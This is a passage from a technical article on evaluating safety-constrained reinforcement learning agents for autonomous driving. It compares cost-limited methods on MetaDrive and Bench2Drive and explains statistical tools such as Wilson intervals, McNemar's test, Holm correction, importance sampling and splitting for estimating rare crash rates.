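MTCDT has a lower mean cost than CDCP, and its average is below the limit of 25. But it exceeds that limit on all three easy tasks, with costs of 37, 33 and 31. Its costs on the medium layout, around 15, bring the average down. CDCP exceeds the limit on one task by 0.2, which is negligible given the standard deviation of about 5 in its cost there.

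MTCPQ would rank first on cost alone because its cost is almost zero, but its reward is negative. On each layout, its reward and cost are also identical in sparse, medium and dense traffic. The number of other cars would almost certainly affect an agent that drove any distance, so MTCPQ's runs probably end or stall before it meets another car.

### Dividing cost by reward

The average cost per run doesn't account for how far an agent drives. Guan and colleagues don't report distance, but reward may serve as a rough substitute, depending on how the simulator calculates it.

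MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes rewards for moving forward and for speed, and a reward or penalty at the end of an episode. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives the default weights. At each step, the agent's reward is the distance it moved along the lane plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 kilometres per hour. Reaching the destination adds 20.

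The speed term distorts the comparison only slightly. Distance per step and the speed reward are both proportional to speed, so with steps of 0.1 seconds the speed term adds about 4.5% to the distance reward at any speed. The final reward matters more, since 20 points are about 6% of CDCP's reward on the easy layout.

The default reward may not apply exactly, because DSRL installs its own modified copy of MetaDrive and researchers sometimes change the reward. For example, *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds terms for turning and steering. The ratio of cost to reward can therefore reveal large differences, but small ones could easily come from other parts of the reward.

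| Task | MTCDT reward | MTCDT cost | MTCDT cost per 100 reward | CDCP reward | CDCP cost | CDCP cost per 100 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasySparse | 175.8 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 326.1 | 25.2 | 7.7 |
| EasyMean | 162.3 | 33.2 | 20.4 | 319.3 | 24.7 | 7.7 |
| EasyDense | 155.5 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 316.5 | 24.4 | 7.7 |
| MediumSparse | 70.0 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 242.8 | 20.7 | 8.5 |
| MediumMean | 73.0 | 15.3 | 21.0 | 236.6 | 19.7 | 8.3 |
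| MediumDense | 70.0 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 237.8 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| HardSparse | 94.3 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 258.0 | 24.9 | 9.7 |
| HardMean | 87.9 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 253.6 | 24.8 | 9.8 |
| HardDense | 86.3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 243.6 | 24.4 | 10.0 |

MTCDT's cost per 100 points of reward is about 20 in every task. Its cost is highest on the easy layout mainly because it gets about twice as far there. It still breaks the limit, because the limit applies to the whole run, but the table contains no evidence that it drives more dangerously on curves than at junctions.

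CDCP has nearly the same raw cost on the easy and hard layouts, but it earns less reward on the hard one, so its cost per unit of reward is about 27% higher there.

Cost per unit of reward also changes the comparison between methods. CMTDD (which the paper also calls MTCDD) has a lower mean cost than CDCP and stays under the limit in all nine tasks. But it earns less than a quarter of CDCP's reward, and its cost per unit of reward is about four times as high. MTCOptiDICE's mean cost is 79% above MTCDT's, but their costs per unit of reward are within 10% of each other, so most of the difference in mean cost probably comes from how far they drive.

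#### How much of the cost is speeding?

For the five methods that actually drive, cost is lower in dense traffic than in sparse traffic in 14 of 15 comparisons on the same layout. This suggests that most of the cost does not come from hitting other cars, since dense traffic has more cars to hit.

Speeding would explain it well, because an agent can drive fast on an empty road but not in a queue of cars. It would also explain why MTCDT's cost rises steadily with reward on such different roads. The results don't split the cost by cause, so this remains a guess, but a lower cost in these tasks shouldn't be described as fewer crashes when it could mean less speeding. Evaluators should log collisions, road departures and speeding separately.

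#### Changing the limit

Guan and colleagues also tested CDCP with other limits, without retraining it.

| Cost limit | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 285.8 | 29.3 |
| 25 | 270.5 | 23.1 |
| 20 | 254.1 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 163.8 | 1.3 |

The cost closely follows the cost limit. With a limit of 0, CDCP earns 61% of the reward and incurs 6% of the cost that it does with a limit of 25. A cost of 23 is therefore largely the result of setting the limit to 25, and is a poor measure of how safely the agent could drive.

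These results are averages over the nine tasks, so they don't show whether each task met its limit. At a limit of 20, the mean cost is 19.93, so any task more than 0.07 above the mean exceeded the limit. Since task costs ranged from 18.8 to 25.2 at a limit of 25, some tasks almost certainly exceeded 20 when the limit was 20.

### Ways of combining tasks

An equal-weight average counts every task equally, so the weight given to each kind of driving depends on how the designer divides it into tasks. If the designer splits motorway merging into three tasks by traffic density but keeps the parked-van scenario as one, merging counts three times as much as the parked van.

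An average across driving tasks can hide a violation in one of them, as results from Liu, Guo and colleagues show. They report cost as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. One of their methods, BC-Safe, imitates only recorded runs that met the limit. Its average cost is 1.2 across the three MetaDrive tasks in their main results, which is over the limit, but 0.58 across all nine, which is well under it. Both sets include HardSparse, where its cost is 3.25. The average is lower across all nine only because that set includes more tasks on which BC-Safe was safer.

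Weighting by exposure is better when the question is about total harm. If $e_k$ is how many encounters of type $k$ a car meets per 1,000 kilometres and $p_k$ is the chance of a collision in each, the expected number of collisions per 1,000 kilometres is

$$\sum_{k} e_k\, p_k.$$

Getting credible values for $e_k$ requires data from real roads. Even without them, an evaluator can check whether the ranking depends on the weights. Here is an invented example with two agents:

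| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 van encounters | 2 | 5 |
| Collisions per 100 merges | 6 | 4 |
| Collisions per 100 encounters, half of them merges | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Collisions per 100 encounters, 80% of them merges | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Agent A is safer in one mix of encounters and agent B in the other, although neither agent changes. The ranking switches when merges make up 60% of encounters. Reporting this threshold is often more useful than reporting one weighted average, because readers may know roughly whether merges are more or less common than that on their own roads.

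The ranking of MTCDT and CDCP is also sensitive to the task weights. MTCDT has the lower average cost when all tasks are weighted equally, which gives the three easy tasks a third of the total weight. If those three tasks had a combined weight above about 39%, CDCP would have the lower cost.

An agent that is safer in every task is also safer overall under any task weights, provided both agents get the same weights. Pooling raw counts weights each task by how often an agent attempts it, so the weights differ when one agent chooses to face a danger more often than the other. Suppose the old agent tries to pass the van 20 times and collides twice, and collides in 2 of 100 merges. The new agent tries to pass 100 times and collides 9 times, and collides in 1 of 100 merges. The new agent has the lower collision rate in both passing (9% against 10%) and merging (1% against 2%), yet its pooled rate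 is 5% and the old agent's is 3.3%.

An agent's result on its worst task is the right measure when safe driving on other tasks should not make up for a dangerous weakness on one. But it ignores the results on the other tasks, and with few runs the worst result is often partly bad luck. Counting the tasks over the limit uses more of the data but treats CDCP's excess of 0.2 the same as MTCOptiDICE's excess of 32. With more tasks, at least one is also more likely to exceed the limit by chance.

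A full table of results avoids these problems but doesn't rank the agents overall. For a safety claim, the evaluator should publish the full table and decide before testing on the weights for the main comparison and a limit that every task has to meet. A developer can then say that the agent has fewer collisions overall and that no task got unacceptably worse.

### Bench2Drive's five abilities

Bench2Drive reports both an overall success rate and an equal-weight mean of the results for five skills, which it calls abilities. Because the two measures weight the skills differently, they rank UniAD and VAD in opposite orders.

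| Ability | Scenario types | Expected routes | UniAD-Base (%) | VAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 16 | 80 | 14.10 | 8.11 |
| Overtaking | 9 | 45 | 17.78 | 24.44 |
| Emergency braking | 12 | 60 | 21.67 | 18.64 |
| Giving way | 2 | 10 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Traffic signs | 18 | 90 | 14.21 | 19.15 |
| Mean of the five abilities | | | 15.55 | 18.07 |
| Success rate over all routes | 44 | 220 | 16.36 | 15.00 |

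UniAD-Base has the higher overall success rate, with 36 successful routes to VAD's 33, but VAD's mean across the abilities is 2.52 points higher. Most of that gap comes from giving way, where VAD succeeded on two routes and UniAD-Base on one. One more success there would raise UniAD-Base's mean by 2 points.

A route in the giving-way group counts nine times as much in the mean as a route that appears only in the traffic-sign group. Thirteen scenario types, mostly at junctions, count twice because they belong to the traffic-sign group and to either the merging or the emergency-braking group. These weights follow from how many scenario types fit under each heading, and nothing suggests that the designers chose them to reflect danger.

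Neither ranking is convincing, since a difference of three routes out of 220 is tiny. The separate results for each task are more informative. For the parked van, VAD's 11 successes in 45 overtaking routes are more relevant than either overall figure. But they still measure success, and a route can fail by timing out without a collision.

Agents with similar overall success rates can also differ widely on individual tasks. Two stronger agents, TCP-traj and ThinkTwice, have overall success rates of 30.00% and 31.23%, but TCP-traj succeeds in 51.67% of emergency-braking routes and ThinkTwice in 35.82%. A developer worried about pedestrians stepping into the road would have good reason to prefer TCP-traj, despite its slightly lower overall rate.

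Some of the percentages don't match the expected number of routes. VAD's 18.64% for emergency braking equals 11 out of 59, although there should be 60 routes. TCP-traj's 24.29% for overtaking can't come from 45 routes or fewer, while its 8.89% for merging equals 4 out of 45, so those two results may have been swapped. Printing the counts next to the percentages would let readers settle such questions.

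### When training on one task harms another

A shared agent may do badly in a task because the task is difficult, or because training on other tasks interfered with it. Interference happens because all tasks adjust the same network. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the training errors in two tasks and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their gradients, the directions in which each error rises fastest. A training step of size $\alpha$ moves the network against the sum of the two, which changes the first task's error by roughly

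$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\alpha\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right).$$

Training on the second task helps the first if their gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients point in opposite directions and $g_2$ is larger, $L_1$ rises, so the agent gets worse at the first task even though the total error falls. For instance, the parked van task might train the network to steer around a slow vehicle ahead, while a motorway exit task trains it to stay behind one.

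Guan and colleagues try to prevent interference between tasks. They give the network a text description of the task and a short example of safe driving in it, so it can tell similar-looking situations apart. They also adjust each task's weight during training so that tasks with large errors don't dominate. When they removed either part, mean reward fell and mean cost rose slightly above the limit. This suggests that interference is real, but the averages don't show which tasks it affected.

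Another of their experiments gives a weak hint of mild interference between tasks. When they trained CDCP on six tasks instead of nine, its reward rose from 326.1 to 328.1 on EasySparse and from 236.6 to 243.6 on MediumMean. But the standard deviations are between 27 and 52, so chance could easily explain both increases.

#### Comparing with single-task agents

The direct way to detect interference is to train a separate agent for each task and compare it with the shared agent in that task. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) did this for junctions without traffic lights in *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic*. In SUMO, a traffic simulator, their results were:

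| Task | Single-task success | Shared agent's success | Single-task time | Shared agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 98.3% | 97.1% | 10.35 s | 9.40 s |
| Right turn | 99.4% | 99.5% | 5.35 s | 6.62 s |

The shared agent did about equally well on right turns. On left turns its success rate was only 1.2 points lower, but its failure rate rose from 1.7% to 2.9%, an increase of 70%. It also turned left faster, so it may have learned a bolder approach there. Averaging the results for both turns would understate the loss on left turns.

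In CARLA, the same researchers report success rates of 89.6% for the single-task agent and 91.2% for the shared one, which was trained on several tasks. This difference doesn't show that the shared agent turns left more safely, because the single-task test contained only left turns, while the shared agent's test appears to have included the easier manoeuvres too. An agent that acted at random also did better on the shared agent's test, succeeding in 63.1% of runs compared with 37.5% on the single-task test.

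Earlier single-task results help explain two of the failures in the nine MetaDrive tasks. MTCPQ adapts CPQ, which Liu, Guo and colleagues trained on one task at a time. On the three tasks in their main results, CPQ also had almost no cost, and it earned less reward than the worst recorded run. CPQ had already failed on single tasks, so interference between tasks isn't needed to explain why MTCPQ hardly drives. The same goes for COptiDICE, which had at least twice the permitted cost on all three single tasks.

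Interference is more plausible in MTCDT, which is based on CDT. On EasyDense, CDT trained on that task alone averaged 0.62 times the limit, while MTCDT reached 1.23 times. On MediumMean, MTCDT was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.75 for CDT. However, Liu, Guo and colleagues averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40, while Guan and colleagues used 25, so the comparison can only suggest where to look for interference.

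A proper test would use the same algorithm, network size, cost limit and test runs for the shared and single-task agents. If both kinds of agent get the same total number of training steps, a shared agent with nine tasks practises each one only about a ninth as much as a single-task agent does, and could do worse for that reason alone. The evaluator should therefore also compare agents that have trained for the same number of steps on the task.

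If the shared agent still has more collisions at the parked van, the developer can retrain it several times, leaving out a different one of the other tasks each time, to see which task is responsible. The developer could then give the parked-van task more weight in training, or use a separate agent for it, before concluding that the cost limit doesn't work.

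## How many test runs are enough

Suppose the old agent collides in 6 of 100 runs at the parked van, and the agent with the cost limit collides in 3. The rate has halved, but two equally safe agents would often differ by at least three collisions in 100 runs. The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how rare collisions are, how small a difference they need to detect, and why the results vary.

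### Why results vary

Results vary for three reasons. Another sample of scenarios would contain different gaps, speeds and weather. The simulator may produce a different outcome when the same agent repeats the same scenario. Training involves random choices controlled by a number called the training seed, so retraining with another seed produces an agent that drives differently.

| What the evaluator repeats | Variation it measures | Question it answers |
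|---|---|---|
| The same agent in the same scenario | The simulator's run-to-run differences | Would this run end the same way again? |
| The same agent in newly drawn scenarios | Scenario selection, plus the simulator's differences | How well does this agent handle this kind of traffic? |
| Training with a new seed, then the same scenarios | Training, plus the simulator's differences | Would the training method work again? |

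If an evaluator trains $S$ agents with one method and runs each of them $R$ times on the same $N$ scenarios, the variance of the average result is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{simulator}}}{S N R}.$$

Repeating the same runs shrinks only the last term. A thousand runs of one agent in one parked-van scenario measure that agent in that scenario very precisely, but provide almost no information about other gaps or the training method.

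#### Differences between identical runs

A fixed seed may not reproduce a CARLA run. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians and found that their positions deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. With a deviation that large, a car that clears the parked van in one run could scrape it in another. They considered deviations of up to 1 centimetre acceptable, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the run stopped at the first collision. One likely cause is parallel computation, whose parts can finish in a different order each time.

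According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially "flaky", meaning that the outcome can change even when the test does not. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario with the same seed, the runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. They also used a robot simulator, Isaac Sim, which reproduced its runs exactly.

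This noise matters less in an average over many scenarios. *VLG-Drive* (2026) describes tests in HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with 420 usable scenarios. A single episode's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, because tiny numerical differences shifted the first plan by a few centimetres and the closed loop amplified them. The noise in the average score over all 420 scenarios is less than one point.

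Strong agents may vary on Bench2Drive by less than the roughly 5 driving-score points that Wang and colleagues report. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained their agent with three seeds, and its driving scores ranged from 95.83 to 97.12. Evaluators should therefore measure their own agents' variation instead of assuming 5 points.

NAVSIM has no run-to-run noise, since it always gives a trained agent the same score on the same scenes. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that agents trained with three different seeds scored within 0.02 points of each other on NAVSIM. All three agents faced the same scenes, so their close scores don't show that NAVSIM measures driving in general to within 0.02 points.

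#### Differences between training seeds

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents in MetaDrive with a cost limit of 25. They compared a standard method with a version that adds a reward based on a vision-language model. In the hardest of three settings, they trained each method with ten seeds, ran every agent for 50 episodes, and called an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100.

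The standard method's catastrophe rate ranged from 14% to 60% across the ten seeds. With seed 456, the rate was 60% for the standard method and 18% for the new one. With seed 789, it was 14% for the standard method and 40% for the new one. A study that used only one of these two seeds could have reported either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

Over all ten seeds, the rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 points. If we treat the 500 episodes per method as independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about 7 to 17 points. Tetteh and Fleming used seeds rather than episodes as the unit of analysis and got 3.2 to 21.8 points, which better reflects the uncertainty in a claim about the method. A separate repetition of the new method with five seeds gave 27.6% instead of 19.4%, so the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

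With 50 episodes per agent, the standard method's rates had a standard deviation of 12.2 points across agents. Chance within the episodes explains a standard deviation of only about 6.6 points, so even with unlimited episodes, the agents would still differ by a standard deviation of about 10 points. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a CARLA study, also bases its intervals on training seeds, although it ran each agent for 60 episodes per town.

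A developer who wants to release one particular agent needs many runs of that agent, and other training seeds matter little. Supporting the claim that cost limits make agents safer requires testing many trained agents.

### The interval around a crash rate

A 95% interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent runs end in a crash, the Wilson interval is

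$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The Wilson interval works better for small counts than the simpler interval $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which shrinks to zero width when there are no collisions. The Wilson interval is 2.8% to 12.5% for the old agent's 6 collisions in 100 runs, and 1.0% to 8.5% for the new agent's 3 collisions.

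If an agent never crashes, the evaluator can ask how high its crash rate $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no crash in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the "rule of three", and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Runs without a crash | Crash rate still plausible |
|---|---|
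| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 220 | Up to 1.4% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut is too rough for five runs. This row is also the most relevant to Bench2Drive's individual scenario types, which have five routes each. An agent that passes the parked van on all five routes could still crash there almost half the time. If it succeeds on four of the five, the Wilson interval for its success rate is still very wide, from 38% to 96%.

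### Comparing two agents

Among the published Bench2Drive results that Wang and colleagues collected, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 70.0% of the 220 routes and SimLingo on 67.3%. That is 154 routes against 148. If we treat all the runs as independent, the margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.700 \times 0.300}{220} + \frac{0.673 \times 0.327}{220}} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 percentage points. The difference is only 2.7 points, so these results don't show which agent is better.

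Before testing, an evaluator can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, each agent needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. If the new agent halves the crash rate, this gives:

| Old crash rate | New crash rate | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
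| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 6% | 3% | 750 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

In every row, the old agent crashes about 40 to 47 times, so the number of crashes matters more than the number of runs. A test in which the old agent crashes only six times is far too small to detect a halving of the crash rate. Detecting a true difference as small as the one between SparseDriveV2 and SimLingo would take about 4,500 runs per agent.

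### Running both agents on the same scenarios

Evaluators comparing two agents can often use fewer runs by testing both on the same scenarios and seeds. Some scenarios are hard for any agent, and pairing ensures that neither agent gets more of them by chance. The evaluator then looks only at the scenarios where one agent crashes and the other passes, because scenarios with matching outcomes don't show which agent is safer.

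Here is an invented test with 200 versions of the parked-van scenario:

| | New agent crashes | New agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent crashes** | 8 | 12 |
| **Old agent passes** | 2 | 178 |

The old agent crashes 20 times and the new one 10 times. In 14 scenarios only one of them crashes, and in 12 of those it is the old agent. If the agents were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that crashes in each of these 14 scenarios. Under that assumption, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a 1.3% chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction.

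The size of the improvement matters too. With $b = 12$ scenarios where only the old agent crashes, $c = 2$ where only the new one does, and $n = 200$, the reduction in crash rate and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 5.0 \pm 3.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the evaluator ignored the pairing and compared 20 crashes in 200 runs with 10 in 200, the result would miss the usual 5% standard, because equally safe agents would show a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. Pairing helps here because the agents mostly crash in the same scenarios. If they had never crashed in the same scenario, one agent would have crashed alone in 20 scenarios and the other in 10, and equally safe agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

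By the same reasoning, the strength of the evidence from SparseDriveV2's lead of six routes depends on how many routes the two agents disagreed on. If they disagreed on only six and SparseDriveV2 won them all, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 40 and SparseDriveV2 won 23, the figure would be 43%. The published success rates would be the same in both cases, so benchmark authors should release the outcome of every route.

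Simulator noise also produces disagreements, but if two agents are equally safe, these favour each agent equally often. The noise makes a real difference harder to detect. An evaluator can measure it by running the old agent twice and counting the scenarios where the results differ. If they differ in 12 of 200 scenarios, most of the 14 disagreements between the old and new agents may be noise, and each scenario needs several runs per agent.

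Trained agents can also be compared in pairs. Li and colleagues compared MOVER with a nearly identical agent that lacks its learned weighting of parts of the scene, using the same three training seeds for both. MOVER succeeded on 2, 1 and 5 more routes out of 220. The 95% interval for the gain in success rate was −1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. MOVER did better in all three pairs, but if the two agents were equally good, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time, since $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. The same agent would have to win at least six pairs out of six to bring that chance below 5%. Li and colleagues counted collisions for only one version of MOVER and for none of the controls, so the closed-loop test can't show whether MOVER crashes less.

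### Runs that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that each run is a separate piece of evidence. Five parked-van routes in different towns still share the same script, and an agent that pulls out too early on one will probably do so on the others. If $m$ runs in each group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bench2Drive has 44 groups of five routes. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an assumption here, its 220 routes would be worth about 73. The margin of error between SparseDriveV2 and SimLingo would grow from 9 to 15 points, and a record of no crashes would allow a rate of about 4% instead of 1.4%.

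This correction applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about scenario types beyond the 44 tested. If only those 44 matter, the differences between them are part of what the test measures, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of routes within each type.

A grouped bootstrap can handle such dependence without a value for $\rho$. To compare two agents on Bench2Drive, the evaluator's software would:

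1. Draw 44 scenario types at random from the 44, allowing repeats, and keep all routes of each type together.
2. Calculate the difference between the agents on this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*PlanContext* (2026) uses this approach for 9,561 test cases from 5,911 scenes, keeping all cases from the same scene together. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates intervals by scene and by driving log, since scenes from one drive share streets and weather. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. In the easiest setting of Tetteh and Fleming, with three seeds per method, its interval excluded zero even though the sample was too small for a conventional exact test to reach the 5% level.

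Treating related collisions as independent can make weak evidence look strong. In an open-loop test, Li and colleagues counted 29 collisions for the control and 18 for MOVER, a reduction of 38%. Even if every collision were independent, two equally safe agents would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. But one planned path can count as a collision at one, two and three seconds, and neighbouring frames come from the same scene, so the researchers say the evidence is even weaker than the 14% figure suggests.

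### Testing several tasks

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally safe agents on the nine MetaDrive tasks of Guan and colleagues, with a separate test at the 5% level for each. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reports a false difference is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%.$$

A developer who runs nine tests at the 5% significance level and then announces safer driving in dense traffic at roundabouts may be reporting a false positive. Tests on related tasks aren't independent, so the exact chance of at least one false positive depends on how the results are correlated, but it can't exceed $9 \times 5\% = 45\%$.

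The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with nine tasks each p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the agents are equal) has to be below 0.56%. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with $0.05/9$, the next with $0.05/8$, and so on until one is not below its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.020 and six larger ones, Bonferroni accepts only the first. Holm accepts the first two, because 0.006 is below $0.05/8 = 0.00625$, and stops at the third.

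Zhu and colleagues apply Holm's correction to groups of tests that they defined beforehand. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) combines the correction with paired tests on the same routes and seeds. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the second version of the agent DiffusionDrive scored 0.003 higher than the first on an extended NAVSIM score, but the gain did not meet their statistical criteria.

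These corrections guard against false claims of a difference, but a safety evaluator must also avoid missing a real deterioration. With 20 runs per task, only a large increase in crashes would be statistically significant, and a developer could present the lack of a significant result as proof that no task got worse. It is better to set a tolerable increase in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and require the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase to stay below that limit in every task.

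If the agent must pass all nine tasks, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, since failing any one task blocks the claim. But the test needs more runs, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing each task would pass all nine only 39% of the time if the results were independent.

#### Repeated looks and many versions

Testing the same comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. If an evaluator checks for significance after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using a sequential test, which divides the permitted error among the planned checks.

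Choosing the best of many versions can greatly inflate its measured success rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 220 routes each, and all have a true success rate of 70%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best version will appear, on average, almost 6 points better than it is. Retesting only the chosen version on new scenarios removes this bias.

#### A plan fixed in advance

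*BranchDrive* (2026), which presents a dataset for predicting the effects of driving actions, follows a strict test plan. The researchers locked the models and metrics before a single evaluation on the test data. They treated each group of 13 possible futures from the same starting point as one statistical unit, and listed claims the results could not support, including any benefit in closed-loop driving.

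For the agent with the cost limit, a plan should state:

- the main comparison and the smallest difference that matters
- the scenarios, the number of runs in each and the number of training seeds
- which runs belong together as a group
- the statistical test, and the correction if there are several claims
- when testing stops, and which technical failures allow a rerun

An evaluator can run a small pilot test to estimate the crash rate and noise level needed to choose the number of runs. The pilot results should not count towards the final comparison if the evaluator used them to pick the scenarios or the measure.

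### Estimating rare crash rates

A good agent may crash so rarely that even a well-designed test produces no crashes. If an agent crashes once in 10,000 runs, estimating its crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or about a million runs. Importance sampling and splitting can estimate such a rate with far fewer runs. Adaptive search finds crashes quickly but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

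#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary simulated traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The evaluator draws $n$ situations from $q$, records $I(x_i) = 1$ for a crash and 0 otherwise, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

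Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 speeds up when the ego vehicle pulls out around the van. In the test, half of them do. Each run with a speeding driver then gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and each run with a normal driver gets $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. In 1,000 runs, the agent crashes in 100 of the 500 with a speeding driver and in none of the others. The estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0002,$$

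or one in 5,000, although 10% of the test runs ended in a crash. In ordinary traffic, 1,000 runs would probably have produced no crash at all.

The example also shows how importance sampling can mislead. A single crash with a normal driver would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. By the rule of three, the crash rate with normal drivers could still be as high as 0.6%, or 30 times the estimate, after 500 runs without a crash. Importance sampling is only reliable if the test also covers the less obvious ways to crash.

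*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses an adaptive version that adjusts $q$ as results come in. In a motorway scenario, it was 2 to 20 times faster than drawing ordinary traffic at random. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times from training the surrounding vehicles to create danger at critical moments. These speed-ups depend on how rare the crashes are and can't be carried over to another agent.

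#### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare crash into stages that are each fairly likely:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3.$$

At the van, the first stage could be pulling out with an oncoming car less than 60 metres away, the second coming within 10 metres of that car, and the third touching it. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs and saves the simulator's state whenever one reaches the first stage. The evaluator then starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random behaviour by the other drivers, and saves the state of each run that reaches the second stage. Another 1,000 runs start from those states to see which reach the third.

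If 10, 20 and 50 out of 1,000 runs get through the three stages, respectively, the estimated crash rate is $0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.05$, or one in 100,000. Under ideal conditions, the standard error is about 40% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 600,000 complete runs for the same precision, compared with 3,000 runs here. The actual error is larger because many later runs descend from the same few early ones. Splitting also misses crashes that skip the chosen stages, such as the agent clipping the van.

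*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied a form of splitting to Openpilot. This version changes the scenario's starting conditions instead of restarting from the middle of a run, which is useful when a simulator can't restore its state exactly.

#### Adaptive search

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose each new scenario, moving towards those in which the agent comes closest to crashing. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for a car to hit pedestrians at a crossing. The more recent scenario generator that Xiao and colleagues trained to produce avoidable collisions serves the same purpose.

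The rule of three assumes that test runs are drawn at random, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the crash rate when a search finds no crashes. Calculating a crash rate from failure-boundary profiles also requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which the profiles don't include.

| Method | Estimates a crash rate? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from ordinary traffic | Yes | Enough runs to see dozens of crashes |
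| Importance sampling | Yes | Known probabilities, and coverage of every way to crash |
| Splitting | Yes | Stages that lead to the crash, and a way to continue from them |
| Adaptive search | No | A measure of how close each run came to a crash |

The rates apply to the simulator's traffic model, which may differ from real traffic. A sensible order is to search for failures, use them to design $q$, and then estimate the rate from new runs with importance sampling. Drawing at least a tenth of those runs from ordinary traffic keeps every weight at 10 or below and means that crashes the search missed can still appear.

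## Testing whether a learned safety mechanism reduces crashes

Even a statistically significant drop in crashes may have a cause other than the cost limit. The new agent may have trained for longer, or it may drive so cautiously that it rarely meets an oncoming car. To rule out such explanations, the evaluator needs to know how the mechanism works, because that determines what switching it off involves and which failures to look for.

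### Four common mechanisms

#### A cost limit with an adjustable penalty

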